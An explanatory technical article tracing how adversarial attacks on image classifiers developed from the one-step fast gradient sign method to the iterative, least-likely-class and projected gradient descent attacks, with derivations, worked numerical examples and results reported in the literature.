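# From the Basic Iterative Method to Projected Gradient Descent: How One-Step Adversarial Attacks Became Multi-Step Attacks

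## What is an adversarial attack, and how does the fast gradient sign method work?

An adversarial attack makes small, deliberate changes to a machine-learning model's input so that the model makes a mistake. Image classifiers are the most studied target. The attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and a neural network that had labelled the photograph correctly then gives it a different label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named such altered images "adversarial examples" and showed that deep networks are vulnerable to them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early instances of such attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies in 2004 that fooled linear spam filters.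 It also describes defending against adversarial examples as a problem that still needs research.

Between 2014 and 2017, one family of these attacks went from taking a single step to taking many. The first of them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes one gradient and takes one step. Later methods differ from it in the number of steps and the starting point, but they all address the same optimisation problem.

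### The loss, the gradient and the budget

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel, while a colour photograph has three values per pixel. The network computes a probability for each class from x and labels the image with the most probable class. These probabilities also depend on the network's parameters θ, the weights set during training, which the attacker does not change.

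Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the network does on an image with true class y. It equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y:

L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x)

If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker adjusts the image to raise it.

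The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written g = ∇ₓL. It has one entry per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. If an entry is 2, increasing that pixel value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02. Back-propagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, also computes this one in a single backward pass through the network.

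Computing g exactly requires the model's weights, so FGSM in its basic form is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the model completely. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but Vassilev and colleagues justify it as a way to test a system against the worst-case adversary.

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could simply replace the cat photograph with one of a dog. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε, the most that any single pixel value may change. The L∞ norm of a vector is the largest absolute value among its entries, so the condition on the change δ is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The inputs that meet this condition form the L∞ ball around x, which is a box despite its name. For an image with three pixel values, it is a cube with sides of length 2ε, centred on the clean image. The attacker may change every pixel value by the full ε at once, because the limit applies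 to each one separately.

Some papers measure brightness from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so a budget ε of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second. The altered image must also remain a valid image, so the allowed set contains only the points in the ball whose values all stay within the scale.

The attack is then a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x + δ a valid image

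Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their account around this problem and treated FGSM and its successors as attempts to solve it. The function to maximise is not concave, so it can have many separate peaks, and no practical method is guaranteed to find the highest.

A high loss also doesn't guarantee a wrong label, which is what the attacker wants. Cevher (2023) illustrates this with four classes in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data*. One perturbation leaves the true class with a probability of 0.49 and a rival with 0.51, so the label is wrong and the loss is 0.71. Another leaves the true class with 0.26 and the rest with 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so the label is still right, yet the loss is 1.35, nearly twice as high. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) warn in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that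 none of the loss-based methods they describe guarantees a misclassification.

### The slower attack that came first

Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. For an image x and a target label l, their attack seeks the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm (Euclidean length) such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

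That exact problem is hard, so they replaced it with an easier one: minimise c·|r| + L(x + r, l), again with the pixels between 0 and 1. The first term penalises large changes, the second penalises any answer other than l, and the constant c sets the balance between them. They solved it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that improves its guess over many rounds and needs new gradients in each. Nobody knows the right c beforehand, so the attack also runs a line search over it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which restates the method with a squared distance, describes this as a search for the c that yields the closest adversarial example. The attack therefore runs a full optimisation for every value of c it tries, for every image.

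Szegedy and colleagues made the image network AlexNet label varied pictures as ostriches, with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0 to 1 scale. On MNIST, distortions of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of a small network to zero. The same network still classified 51% of the digits correctly under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left them hardly readable, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

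One could in principle train a network on its own adversarial examples, but in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) judged this impractical while each example needed its own computationally intensive optimisation, so they wanted a method that took less computation.

### Deriving the sign step

FGSM gets its speed from replacing the loss with a straight-line approximation around the clean image:

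L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. The constraint lets each δᵢ range from −ε to +ε whatever the other entries do, and so the problem falls apart into n tiny problems, one per pixel value. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε. Where gᵢ is negative it is −ε, because a negative times a negative again adds to the loss. Either way the pixel contributes ε|gᵢ|. Putting the pixels back together gives the whole attack:

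δ = ε · sign(g)

Here sign(g) replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. (An entry of exactly zero gives no reason to move either way; *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015), which derives FGSM as a special case of a wider family, sets its sign to 0.) The predicted rise in the loss is the sum of the contributions:

predicted gain = ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

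The sum of absolute values is the L1 norm of the gradient. It appears because the budget is a box, and a different budget would give a different best step. If the attacker instead had to keep the Euclidean length of δ below ε, the best step would be along the gradient itself, and the loss would rise by about ε times the gradient's Euclidean length. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves the general rule that, to a first approximation, an attack of size ε in any norm raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The L1 norm is the dual of L∞, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

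Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the budget is ε = 0.1, and back-propagation returns the gradient (2.0, −0.5, 0.1).

| Pixel | Clean value | Gradient | Step | New value | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | +0.1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The total gain is 0.26, which is the budget (0.1) times the sum of the absolute gradient entries (2.6). The third pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is twenty times smaller. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry equals the budget, would be (0.1, −0.025, 0.005) and would gain about 0.21, because it leaves most of the budget on pixels 2 and 3 unused. If the third pixel had started at 0.95, the sign step would have pushed it to 1.05, and the attacker would have had to clip it to 1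 to keep the image valid.

If the network began with a probability of 0.80 on the true class, a gain of 0.26 in the loss would lower that to about 0.62, and the predicted label would stay the same. The effect can be much larger on real images because they have far more pixels. For an image with 784 values and gradient entries a hundredth as large on average, the same budget yields a predicted gain of 0.68, which lowers the probability from 0.80 to about 0.41.

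Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by showing how many small changes to an input can add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign step shifts the output by εmn. That shift grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one pixel stays at ε. Random noise has a smaller effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If all the gradient entries have the same size, the sign step changes the linearised loss by εn times that size, while random changes of ±ε typically change it by about ε√n times that size. For 784 pixels, the sign step's effect is about 28 times larger.

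### What the method did in 2014

FGSM needs one call to back-propagation per image. Goodfellow and colleagues first tested it on MNIST digits, with ε = 0.25 and pixels between 0 and 1. A maxout network, then among the best types of network on this task, misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Such networks misclassified about 1% of clean digits. A shallow softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers, misclassified 99.9% of its adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 79.3%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of its adversarial examples at ε = 0.1.

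A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, and anyone can see it. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it for MNIST because the pixels there are nearly all ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. For ImageNet photographs they used an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and that was enough to make the network GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon. These results come from testing undefended networks of 2014 against the weakest attack in the family, so they are little guide to how a defended network would do against a stronger one.

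For logistic regression, the derivation involves no approximation. The model separates two classes with a single weighted sum of the pixels, and its loss always rises as that sum moves towards the wrong side. Although the loss is curved, the sign step maximises it within the budget because it moves the sum as far as the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25.

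### One gradient for the whole ball

A deep network does not guarantee that the straight-line approximation of the loss holds away from the clean image. FGSM still uses the gradient at that image to choose a point at the edge of the ball. Cevher states that this single step makes sense only if the approximation holds for every δ within the budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought the linearity assumption held well enough, since networks built from piecewise-linear parts tend to behave linearly. They supported this with a plot for one handwritten 4, in which the scores for the ten digits changed in visibly straight segments as ε grew. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption more directly. They developed a way to find every point where a piecewise-linear network changes slope along a given line, and applied it to the line from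 a clean image to its misclassified FGSM counterpart. That line crossed many linear pieces, more than a line of the same length in a random direction, and the gradient on those pieces differed from the gradient at the clean image by more than 250% on average.

That is strong evidence against the approximation, but it does not contradict the 2014 error rates, because a step can fool a classifier without raising the loss by the ε‖g‖₁ that the approximation predicts. If the approximation is poor, though, the sign step may be far from the best step within the budget. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations whose inner product with the clean-image gradient is negative. FGSM can never produce one of these, because it moves each pixel it changes in the direction given by the sign of the gradient.

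The third pixel in the worked example shows how this can happen. Its gradient entry is only 0.1, so a slight curve in the loss could make it negative after the pixels have moved by 0.02. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it would still increase that pixel by the full 0.1, and most of that increase would lower the loss.

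## How does the basic iterative method turn one gradient step into many?

In July 2016 Kurakin and colleagues proposed the basic iterative method (BIM), which some papers call I-FGSM. They presented it as a straightforward extension of FGSM. BIM takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each one, so it can correct FGSM's wrong moves. Each step has size α, which is smaller than the budget ε, and a clipping rule keeps the image inside the allowed set.

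### The update, line by line

The whole method fits in two lines:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The first line starts the attack at the clean image, so the first gradient is the one FGSM uses. In the second line, which is one iteration, back-propagation computes the gradient of the loss at xₜ, the image after t steps. Each pixel value moves up or down by α, according to the sign of its gradient entry. Clip then resets any pixel value that has left its permitted range to the nearest value inside it. If a pixel's clean value is 250 on the 0 to 255 scale and ε is 16, its range is 234 to 255, because 250 + 16 would exceed the maximum of 255. The attack repeats the second line a fixed number of times and returns the last image.

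Every step uses the true label y. Clip limits the change from the clean image x, not from the previous image, so twenty steps of size 1 cannot add up to more than ε. With one iteration and α equal to ε, BIM is FGSM with clipping.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio write in a follow-up paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), that iterative methods typically do not rely on any approximation of the model. This is not quite true of BIM, which still treats the loss as linear at every step, although only over a distance of α. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), Moon, An and Song more accurately describe multi-step attacks as solving FGSM's linear problem again at each step with an updated gradient.

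### Eight steps on two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixel values, and write a and b for the changes to them. The loss, measured from its level at the clean image, is

L(a, b) = 2a + b − 3ab

The budget is ε = 1, and the example ignores the limits of the brightness scale. Raising either pixel alone raises the loss, but because of the last term, raising both adds less to the loss than the first two terms suggest. The gradient is (2 − 3b, 1 − 3a), which equals (2, 1) at the clean image.

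Both entries of the gradient are positive, so FGSM moves both pixels up by the full budget and lands on (1, 1). The straight-line approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 3, but the true loss at (1, 1) is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, the same as at the start.

BIM with α = 0.25 takes a different route:

| Step | Starting point | Gradient there | Signs | New point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | +, + | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.56 |
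| 2 | (0.25, 0.25) | (1.25, 0.25) | +, + | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | +, − | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.19 |
| 4 | (0.75, 0.25) | (1.25, −1.25) | +, − | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | (2, −2) | +, − | (1, −0.25) | 2.5 |
| 6 | (1, −0.25) | (2.75, −2) | +, − | (1, −0.5) | 3 |
| 7 | (1, −0.5) | (3.5, −2) | +, − | (1, −0.75) | 3.5 |
| 8 | (1, −0.75) | (4.25, −2) | +, − | (1, −1) | 4 |

For two steps, BIM moves along the same diagonal as FGSM. The gradient for the second pixel turns negative once a exceeds one third, so BIM decreases that pixel from the third step on, when it next recomputes the gradient. In steps 5 to 8, the first pixel would move to 1.25, but Clip returns it to 1. A ninth step would change nothing, because both pixels are at their limits and the gradient pushes them further out.

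No attacker could do better here than (1, −1). The loss is linear in each pixel separately, so its maximum over the box must lie at a corner, and the four corners have losses of 0, 4, 2 and −6. BIM does not always find this maximum. At (−1, 1), the corner with loss 2, the gradient is (−1, 4), which points out of the box, so a run that came near that corner would finish there instead of reaching 4.

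### The step size and the number of steps

Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. This is the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, so every intermediate image has whole-number pixel values and the result can be saved without rounding. At this step size, a pixel value needs at least ε steps to change by the full ε.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" sets the number of iterations to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This heuristic gives the image enough steps to reach the edge of the ε-ball while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

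| ε | ε + 4 | 1.25ε | Iterations | Steps beyond ε | Gradients for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 250,000 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 500,000 |
| 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| 32 | 36 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 1,800,000 |

The two formulas agree at ε = 16. Below that, 1.25ε is smaller, and above it, ε + 4 is smaller. At ε = 2 the rule gives 2.5 iterations, and Kurakin and colleagues do not state how they rounded it. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) rounds the result down in its version of the formula.

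The few steps beyond ε leave little room for changes of direction. A pixel value that moves one step the wrong way uses two iterations, one to move away and one to return to its clean value. At ε = 4, the rule leaves too few iterations for the pixel to then reach the opposite limit. At ε = 8, the pixel can still reach it after one wrong step, and from ε = 16 upwards after two. In the two-pixel example the budget is four steps wide, so the same rule would allow five iterations and stop at (1, −0.25). The loss there is 2.5, compared with 0 for FGSM and 4 after three more steps.

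Some later researchers fixed the number of steps T and set α = ε/T. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, point out that this keeps the total change within ε without clipping to the ball. But a pixel value changes by the full ε only if all T steps move it in the same direction.

### What the extra steps cost

Each iteration takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. At ε = 16, BIM runs twenty iterations per image, so it takes twenty times as much computation as FGSM. An attacker can process many images in parallel, but the iterations for each image must run one after another because each gradient depends on the image that the previous step produced.

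For an undefended network, most of these steps may be unnecessary. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with ε = 4 and a step size of α = ε/4 = 1. The median number of iterations needed to fool it was three, while Kurakin and colleagues' rule would run five. An attacker who only wants a wrong label can check the label after each step and stop when it changes. The published BIM has no such check and keeps raising the loss for the remaining steps.

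### FGSM and BIM on 50,000 photographs

Kurakin and colleagues first compared the attacks on digital files, before testing images that had been printed and photographed. They attacked Inception v3, a Google network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, using all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and budgets from ε = 2 to ε = 128. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is the network's first choice, and top-5 accuracy, the share whose true class is among its first five.

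At ε = 2, the smallest budget, FGSM already cut top-1 accuracy by about half and top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Raising ε to 32 made almost no further difference. Beyond that point accuracy slowly declined, and at ε = 128 it was close to zero. BIM was the stronger attack for budgets below 48, after which it stopped improving. (A variant of BIM that steers towards the class the network considers least probable did better than both at small budgets.)

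The follow-up paper supplies exact figures for the same network design. FGSM's top-1 error rate stayed between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32. Under BIM, top-1 accuracy fell from 78.3% on clean images to 31.4% at ε = 2, 28.1% at ε = 4, 26.4% at ε = 8 and 25.9% at ε = 16. Almost all of the damage therefore came from the first two or three steps. Kurakin and colleagues also ran both attacks at ε = 16 on 1,000 random images for each of four networks, and measured these error rates:

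| Network | FGSM, top-1 | BIM, top-1 | FGSM, top-5 | BIM, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 65% | 78% | 46% | 76% |
| Inception v3, trained again from a new random start | 66% | 79% | 46% | 76% |
| Inception v3 with a different activation function | 70% | 74% | 55% | 74% |
| Inception v4 | 62% | 73% | 40% | 70% |

BIM's top-1 error is 4 to 13 percentage points higher than FGSM's, and its top-5 error is 19 to 30 points higher. BIM's top-5 error nearly equals its top-1 error, so when it fooled a network, it usually pushed the true class out of the top five. FGSM often pushed the true class down only a place or two. This difference fits the way BIM works, since it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed.

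### Why both curves flatten

FGSM's flat stretch follows from its use of a single gradient. For a given image, sign(g) is the same at every budget, so the adversarial images for ε = 2, 8 and 32 all lie on one straight line from the clean image. A larger budget only moves the image further along that line, and the loss need not keep rising there. In the two-pixel example, the loss along FGSM's line is 3ε − 3ε², which peaks at 0.75 when ε is 0.5 and returns to zero when ε is 1. If real images behave similarly, a larger ε fools some new images but no longer fools some that a smaller step did, so overall accuracy hardly changes. When Dong and colleagues ran FGSM on Inception v3 with budgets from 1 to 40, its success rate even fell at the larger budgets, which they attributed mainly to the failure of the linearity assumption.

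The decline beyond ε = 32 reflects damage to the image more than the quality of the attack. FGSM adds noise of size ε to the whole image, and Kurakin and colleagues note that at high budgets this destroys the content until people cannot recognise it either. BIM makes finer changes that leave the picture intact, which is probably why its advantage ended at about ε = 48, where FGSM had begun to cause more errors by destroying the image. Kurakin and colleagues limited the rest of their experiments to ε ≤ 16, where people see at most a little noise and BIM was the better attack.

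BIM's own plateau is harder to explain, and Kurakin and colleagues reported it without giving a reason. The fixed step size may be part of the reason. With α = 1, no pixel can change by more than 16 before step 17, so the runs for ε = 16 and ε = 32 produce identical images for their first 16 steps. The larger budget only lets the same path continue for longer, which doesn't help if the path for some image has already begun to circle a low local maximum of the loss.

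This plateau can't be a general limit of the method, because Dong and colleagues' iterative FGSM, also run with α = 1 against Inception v3, soon reached a 100% success rate as the budget grew. In a separate test at ε = 16 with only ten iterations, it fooled Inception v3 on all 1,000 images, while FGSM fooled it on 72.3%. They used only images that the networks had originally classified correctly, but this does not explain the gap, because in the 2016 figures Inception v3 still classified about a third of such images correctly after BIM at ε = 16. Too few steps can't explain it either, since the 2016 rule allowed twenty. The most likely remaining causes are the particular trained network and the code, so the plateau is weak evidence about BIM itself.

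Other measurements on Inception v3 also show that many steps find perturbations that a single step misses. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared a single step towards the least likely class with an iterative attack on 1,000 random test images. On average, the single step reached only about 19% of the iterative attack's loss. The two attacks' perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If both attacks had moved every pixel value by the full budget, they would have agreed on the direction for about 57% of pixel values, compared with 50% by chance. In the two-pixel example, FGSM's (1, 1) and BIM's (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.

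### Why the result need not lie on the edge

FGSM normally moves every pixel value to its limit, so its result is a corner of the box. In BIM, a pixel value reaches its limit only if its steps in one direction outnumber those in the other by enough to cover the whole budget. A gradient that changes sign can prevent this. Suppose the loss peaks when a certain pixel has risen by 3.5 levels, and the other pixels hardly affect where that peak is. With α = 1, the pixel climbs to +4 and then alternates between +3 and +4 for the rest of the run, even if the budget is 32.

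Pixels whose gradient signs are nearly random stay even closer to their clean values. After 36 random steps of size 1, a pixel is typically about 6 away from its starting value. This agrees with what Kurakin and colleagues saw in images made at ε = 32, where the iterative methods produced finer perturbations than FGSM and did not always choose a point on the border of the ε-neighborhood.

Short runs also help explain why BIM leaves many pixel values partway to their limits. Moon and colleagues ran projected gradient descent, a later multi-step attack in the same family, until it converged on CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8. Most of the resulting perturbations were at the corners of the ball, and they report similar results for ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 network had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images, so it isn't directly comparable to the undefended Inception v3. Still,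 the result suggests that many of the values BIM leaves partway would have reached their limits in a longer run.

Longer runs eventually stop helping, though. Each image in BIM depends only on the previous one, so once a run returns to an earlier image, it repeats the same loop forever. With α = 1 and whole-number pixel values, every run eventually enters a loop because the set of allowed images is finite. Doldo and colleagues found that attacks with a fixed step size often end this way when they fail to fool the model, in many cases alternating between two points on the surface of the ball. A point lies on the surface as soon as one pixel value has used its full budget, so the other pixel values in such a loop can still alternate well inside their limits.

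## Why would an attacker aim for the least likely class?

FGSM and BIM are called untargeted attacks because they push an image away from its true class, and any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack fixes the wrong class in advance, as Szegedy and colleagues did when they altered images of other things so that AlexNet classified them as ostriches. Which kind matters depends on the attacker's goal. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

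Kurakin and colleagues had a simpler motive in 2016. They wanted more interesting mistakes, such as a dog labelled as an airplane. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten quite distinct classes, so any mistake is a clear one. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and an untargeted attack can succeed there by swapping one breed of sled dog for another. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, give the Siberian husky and the Alaskan malamute as an example, and note that confusing them is easy and relatively harmless. The iterative least-likely-class method of Kurakin and colleagues therefore steers each image towards the class that the network considers least probable, which for a well-trained classifier usually looks nothing like the true one.

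### BIM's loop with the sign reversed

The attack first runs the network on the clean image and picks the class with the lowest probability, written y_LL. It then repeats BIM's update with two changes:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y_LL)) )

The loss now uses y_LL in place of the true label, and the plus sign has become a minus. Lowering this loss raises the target's probability, so the attacker steps against the gradient. Kurakin and colleagues kept BIM's clipping, step size of 1 and number of iterations, so at ε = 16 the attack takes twenty steps, plus at most one extra forward pass to choose the target. The attacker chooses the target from the clean image and keeps it for the whole run.

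The true label appears nowhere in this procedure, so an attacker can use it on a photograph that nobody has labelled. (The same property later made targeted steps useful for training, because a network trained on FGSM images can learn to infer the true label from the perturbation.)

Lowering the target's loss below 0.69 also guarantees that the network outputs the target, because the target then holds more than half of the probability. In Cevher's four-class example, by contrast, the label stayed correct even when the true class's loss reached 1.35. The attack may not be able to push the target's loss that low within the budget, however.

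### How strong it was

In their experiment with printed photographs, Kurakin and colleagues also measured accuracy on the digital files before printing, using 102 random images for each attack. At ε = 16, Inception v3 correctly labelled 36.3% of the images after FGSM, 28.4% after BIM, and 1.0% (one image) after the least-likely-class method.

The samples were small and differed from attack to attack, but Kurakin and colleagues found the same pattern in their follow-up paper, which used all 50,000 validation images. The table gives the accuracy that remained on an Inception v3 network with ordinary training:

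| ε | BIM, top-1 | Least likely class, top-1 | BIM, top-5 | Least likely class, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4% | 23.3% | 43.1% | 49.3% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 5.5% | 34.8% | 18.8% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 1.8% | 30.2% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 25.9% | 0.7% | 28.8% | 4.4% |

The least-likely-class method does not plateau as BIM does. BIM does better in only one column, top-5 accuracy at ε = 2, probably because it directly pushes the true class down, while a short run towards a distant target can leave the true class among the first five. On 1,000 images and four networks, the least-likely-class method caused top-1 error rates of 99% to 100% at ε = 16, compared with 73% to 79% for BIM.

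These error rates count every image that lost its true label, whether or not it ended up with the intended one. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the iterative attack, aimed at the least likely class, still had a success rate close to 100% under the harder criterion of reaching the intended label.

### Why the harder goal gave the better attack

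Any image that reaches a wrong target class also counts as a success for an untargeted attack, so a perfect untargeted attack could never do worse than a targeted one. The targeted attack's advantage must therefore come from how it searches for adversarial images.

A network's last layer gives each class i a score zᵢ, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss in these terms. Since the probabilities add up to 1, one can rearrange it as a sum over the wrong classes:

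∇ₓL(x, y) = Σ pᵢ (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y), over all classes i other than y

Each wrong class pulls the image in the direction that raises its score relative to the true class, with a weight equal to its current probability. BIM therefore mostly follows whichever wrong classes are already ahead, and these can change from step to step. When the attacker descends the loss for a target t, the direction is

−∇ₓL(x, t) = Σ pᵢ (∇z_t − ∇zᵢ), over all classes i other than t

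Every term now raises the target's score. If the network starts out confident in the true class, the sum is almost exactly ∇z_t − ∇z_y, so the attack increases the difference between the target's score and the true class's score.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how an attack can fail when it pursues the highest-scoring wrong class. The example has one input value, three classes and a linear classifier, and the attacker can change the input by any δ between −1 and 1. The score of wrong class A minus the score of the true class is −0.5 + 0.3δ. For wrong class B, the difference is −0.5 − 0.8δ. Class A can never overtake the true class, because its difference is at most −0.2, at δ = 1. Class B overtakes it at δ = −1, where the difference is 0.3. If an untargeted attack starts at any δ above zero, A is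 the higher-scoring wrong class, so the attack moves to δ = 1 and stops there with the label unchanged. An attack aimed at B reaches δ = −1 from any starting point.

An attack aimed at class A would always fail, so fixing a target helps only if the perturbation budget lets the image reach that class. On undefended ImageNet networks, a budget of ε = 16 seems to be enough to reach nearly any class, even the least likely one.

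The untargeted attack can also fail when the network is extremely confident in the true class y. The weights in the attack's gradient add up to 1 − p_y, and if the computer rounds this to zero, the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a defended CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing all the network's logits by a constant, which never changes the predicted label, made the same attack far more effective. A targeted attack avoids the problem at the start, when its weights add up to nearly 1. Vanishing gradients probably explain little of BIM's weakness on Inception v3, though, because Kurakin and colleagues trained that network with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence.

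### One step towards a target

The follow-up paper also introduced single-step versions. "Step l.l." moves the clean image by the full budget towards the least likely class:

x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

"Step rnd." does the same with a randomly chosen class. Both need one gradient, like FGSM. Putting the paper's figures side by side separates the effect of the target from the effect of the extra steps. They are top-1 accuracies for Inception v3 at ε = 16:

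| Direction | One step | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the true class | 35% (FGSM) | 25.9% (BIM) |
| Towards the least likely class | 29.5% (step l.l.) | 0.7% |

The FGSM figure comes from 1,000 images and the others from all 50,000, so small differences mean little. Adding a target to a single-step attack lowers accuracy by about 6 points, and adding steps without a target lowers it by about 9. Doing both lowers it by 34. Apparently, one gradient step is not enough to reach a distant class, but repeated steps can make progress because they all aim at the same target. Step l.l. also levels off as FGSM does, with accuracy at 27.2% for budgets of 4 and 8 and slightly higher at 16.

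### When the target is out of reach

Even on ordinary networks, the least likely class is harder to reach than other targets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) measured how much I-FGSM had to distort a digit to reach different targets on four small MNIST networks. The least likely class took 1.4 to 1.9 times as much distortion as the second most likely class, and a random class fell in between. An attacker with a large distortion budget can still reach the least likely class. Adversarial training increases the distortion needed for every target, and the most distant targets may then require more than the budget allows.

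Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, ran single-step attacks at ε = 8 on three CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained on attacked images. Accuracy was 47% to 63% under FGSM, 44% to 64% under a step towards the "most confusing" class (the wrong class with the highest probability), and 71% to 80% under a step towards the least likely class. Their explanation is that a slight change can hardly turn an image into something that looks very different.

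Wang and Zhang found a similar gap on ImageNet using 100-step attacks, which can search further than one-step attacks. At ε = 16, their largest network kept 7.4% accuracy against an untargeted attack and 26.6% against one that aimed at random classes. A network by Xie and colleagues kept 7.3% and 41.7% against the same two attacks. With 1,000 classes, a random target is usually far from the true class. Xie and colleagues had trained their network against random targets, which may account for part of its larger gap. Testing it only against random targets would have made it look more than five times as robust as it was against the untargeted attack.

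Later work also found that targets lose their advantage on robust models. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) found that ten-step PGD was weaker with random targets than with no target against the defence it proposes. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) studied attacks that query a model without seeing its gradients. Committing to a target helped on images of medium difficulty against an undefended ResNet-50, but made no significant difference against two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, even when the attacker knew the best target in advance. On one of the two, a ResNet-50, about four in five images were either misclassified within 100 iterations or never misclassified, so a better direction could have helped on only 9 or 10. The test used only 50 images, so it could have missed a small effect.

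Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to use both targeted and untargeted attacks when they evaluate a defence, and to state which they used.

### Trying several classes in turn

An attacker who might choose a bad target can try several. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* attacked every wrong class in 2016 and reported the easiest as the "best case" and the hardest as the "worst case". Gowal and colleagues later applied the idea to PGD, the multi-step attack that usually begins at a random point in the ball. Their MultiTargeted attack runs PGD at least once for each wrong class t, maximises z_t − z_y each time, and succeeds if any run changes the label. Its goal is still untargeted, since any wrong label will do.

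For a linear classifier, MultiTargeted, which makes one run per wrong class, provably finds an optimal perturbation if the allowed set is convex, as the L∞ ball is. Each run maximizes the difference between one wrong class's score and the true class's score. This difference is linear, so the run can't get stuck at a local maximum below the best one. An untargeted attack maximizes the largest of these differences, and it can get stuck that way. In a million random three-class linear problems, untargeted PGD with two random starts found 96.2% of the possible misclassifications, and 92.4% when only one wrong class was reachable. MultiTargeted found them all.

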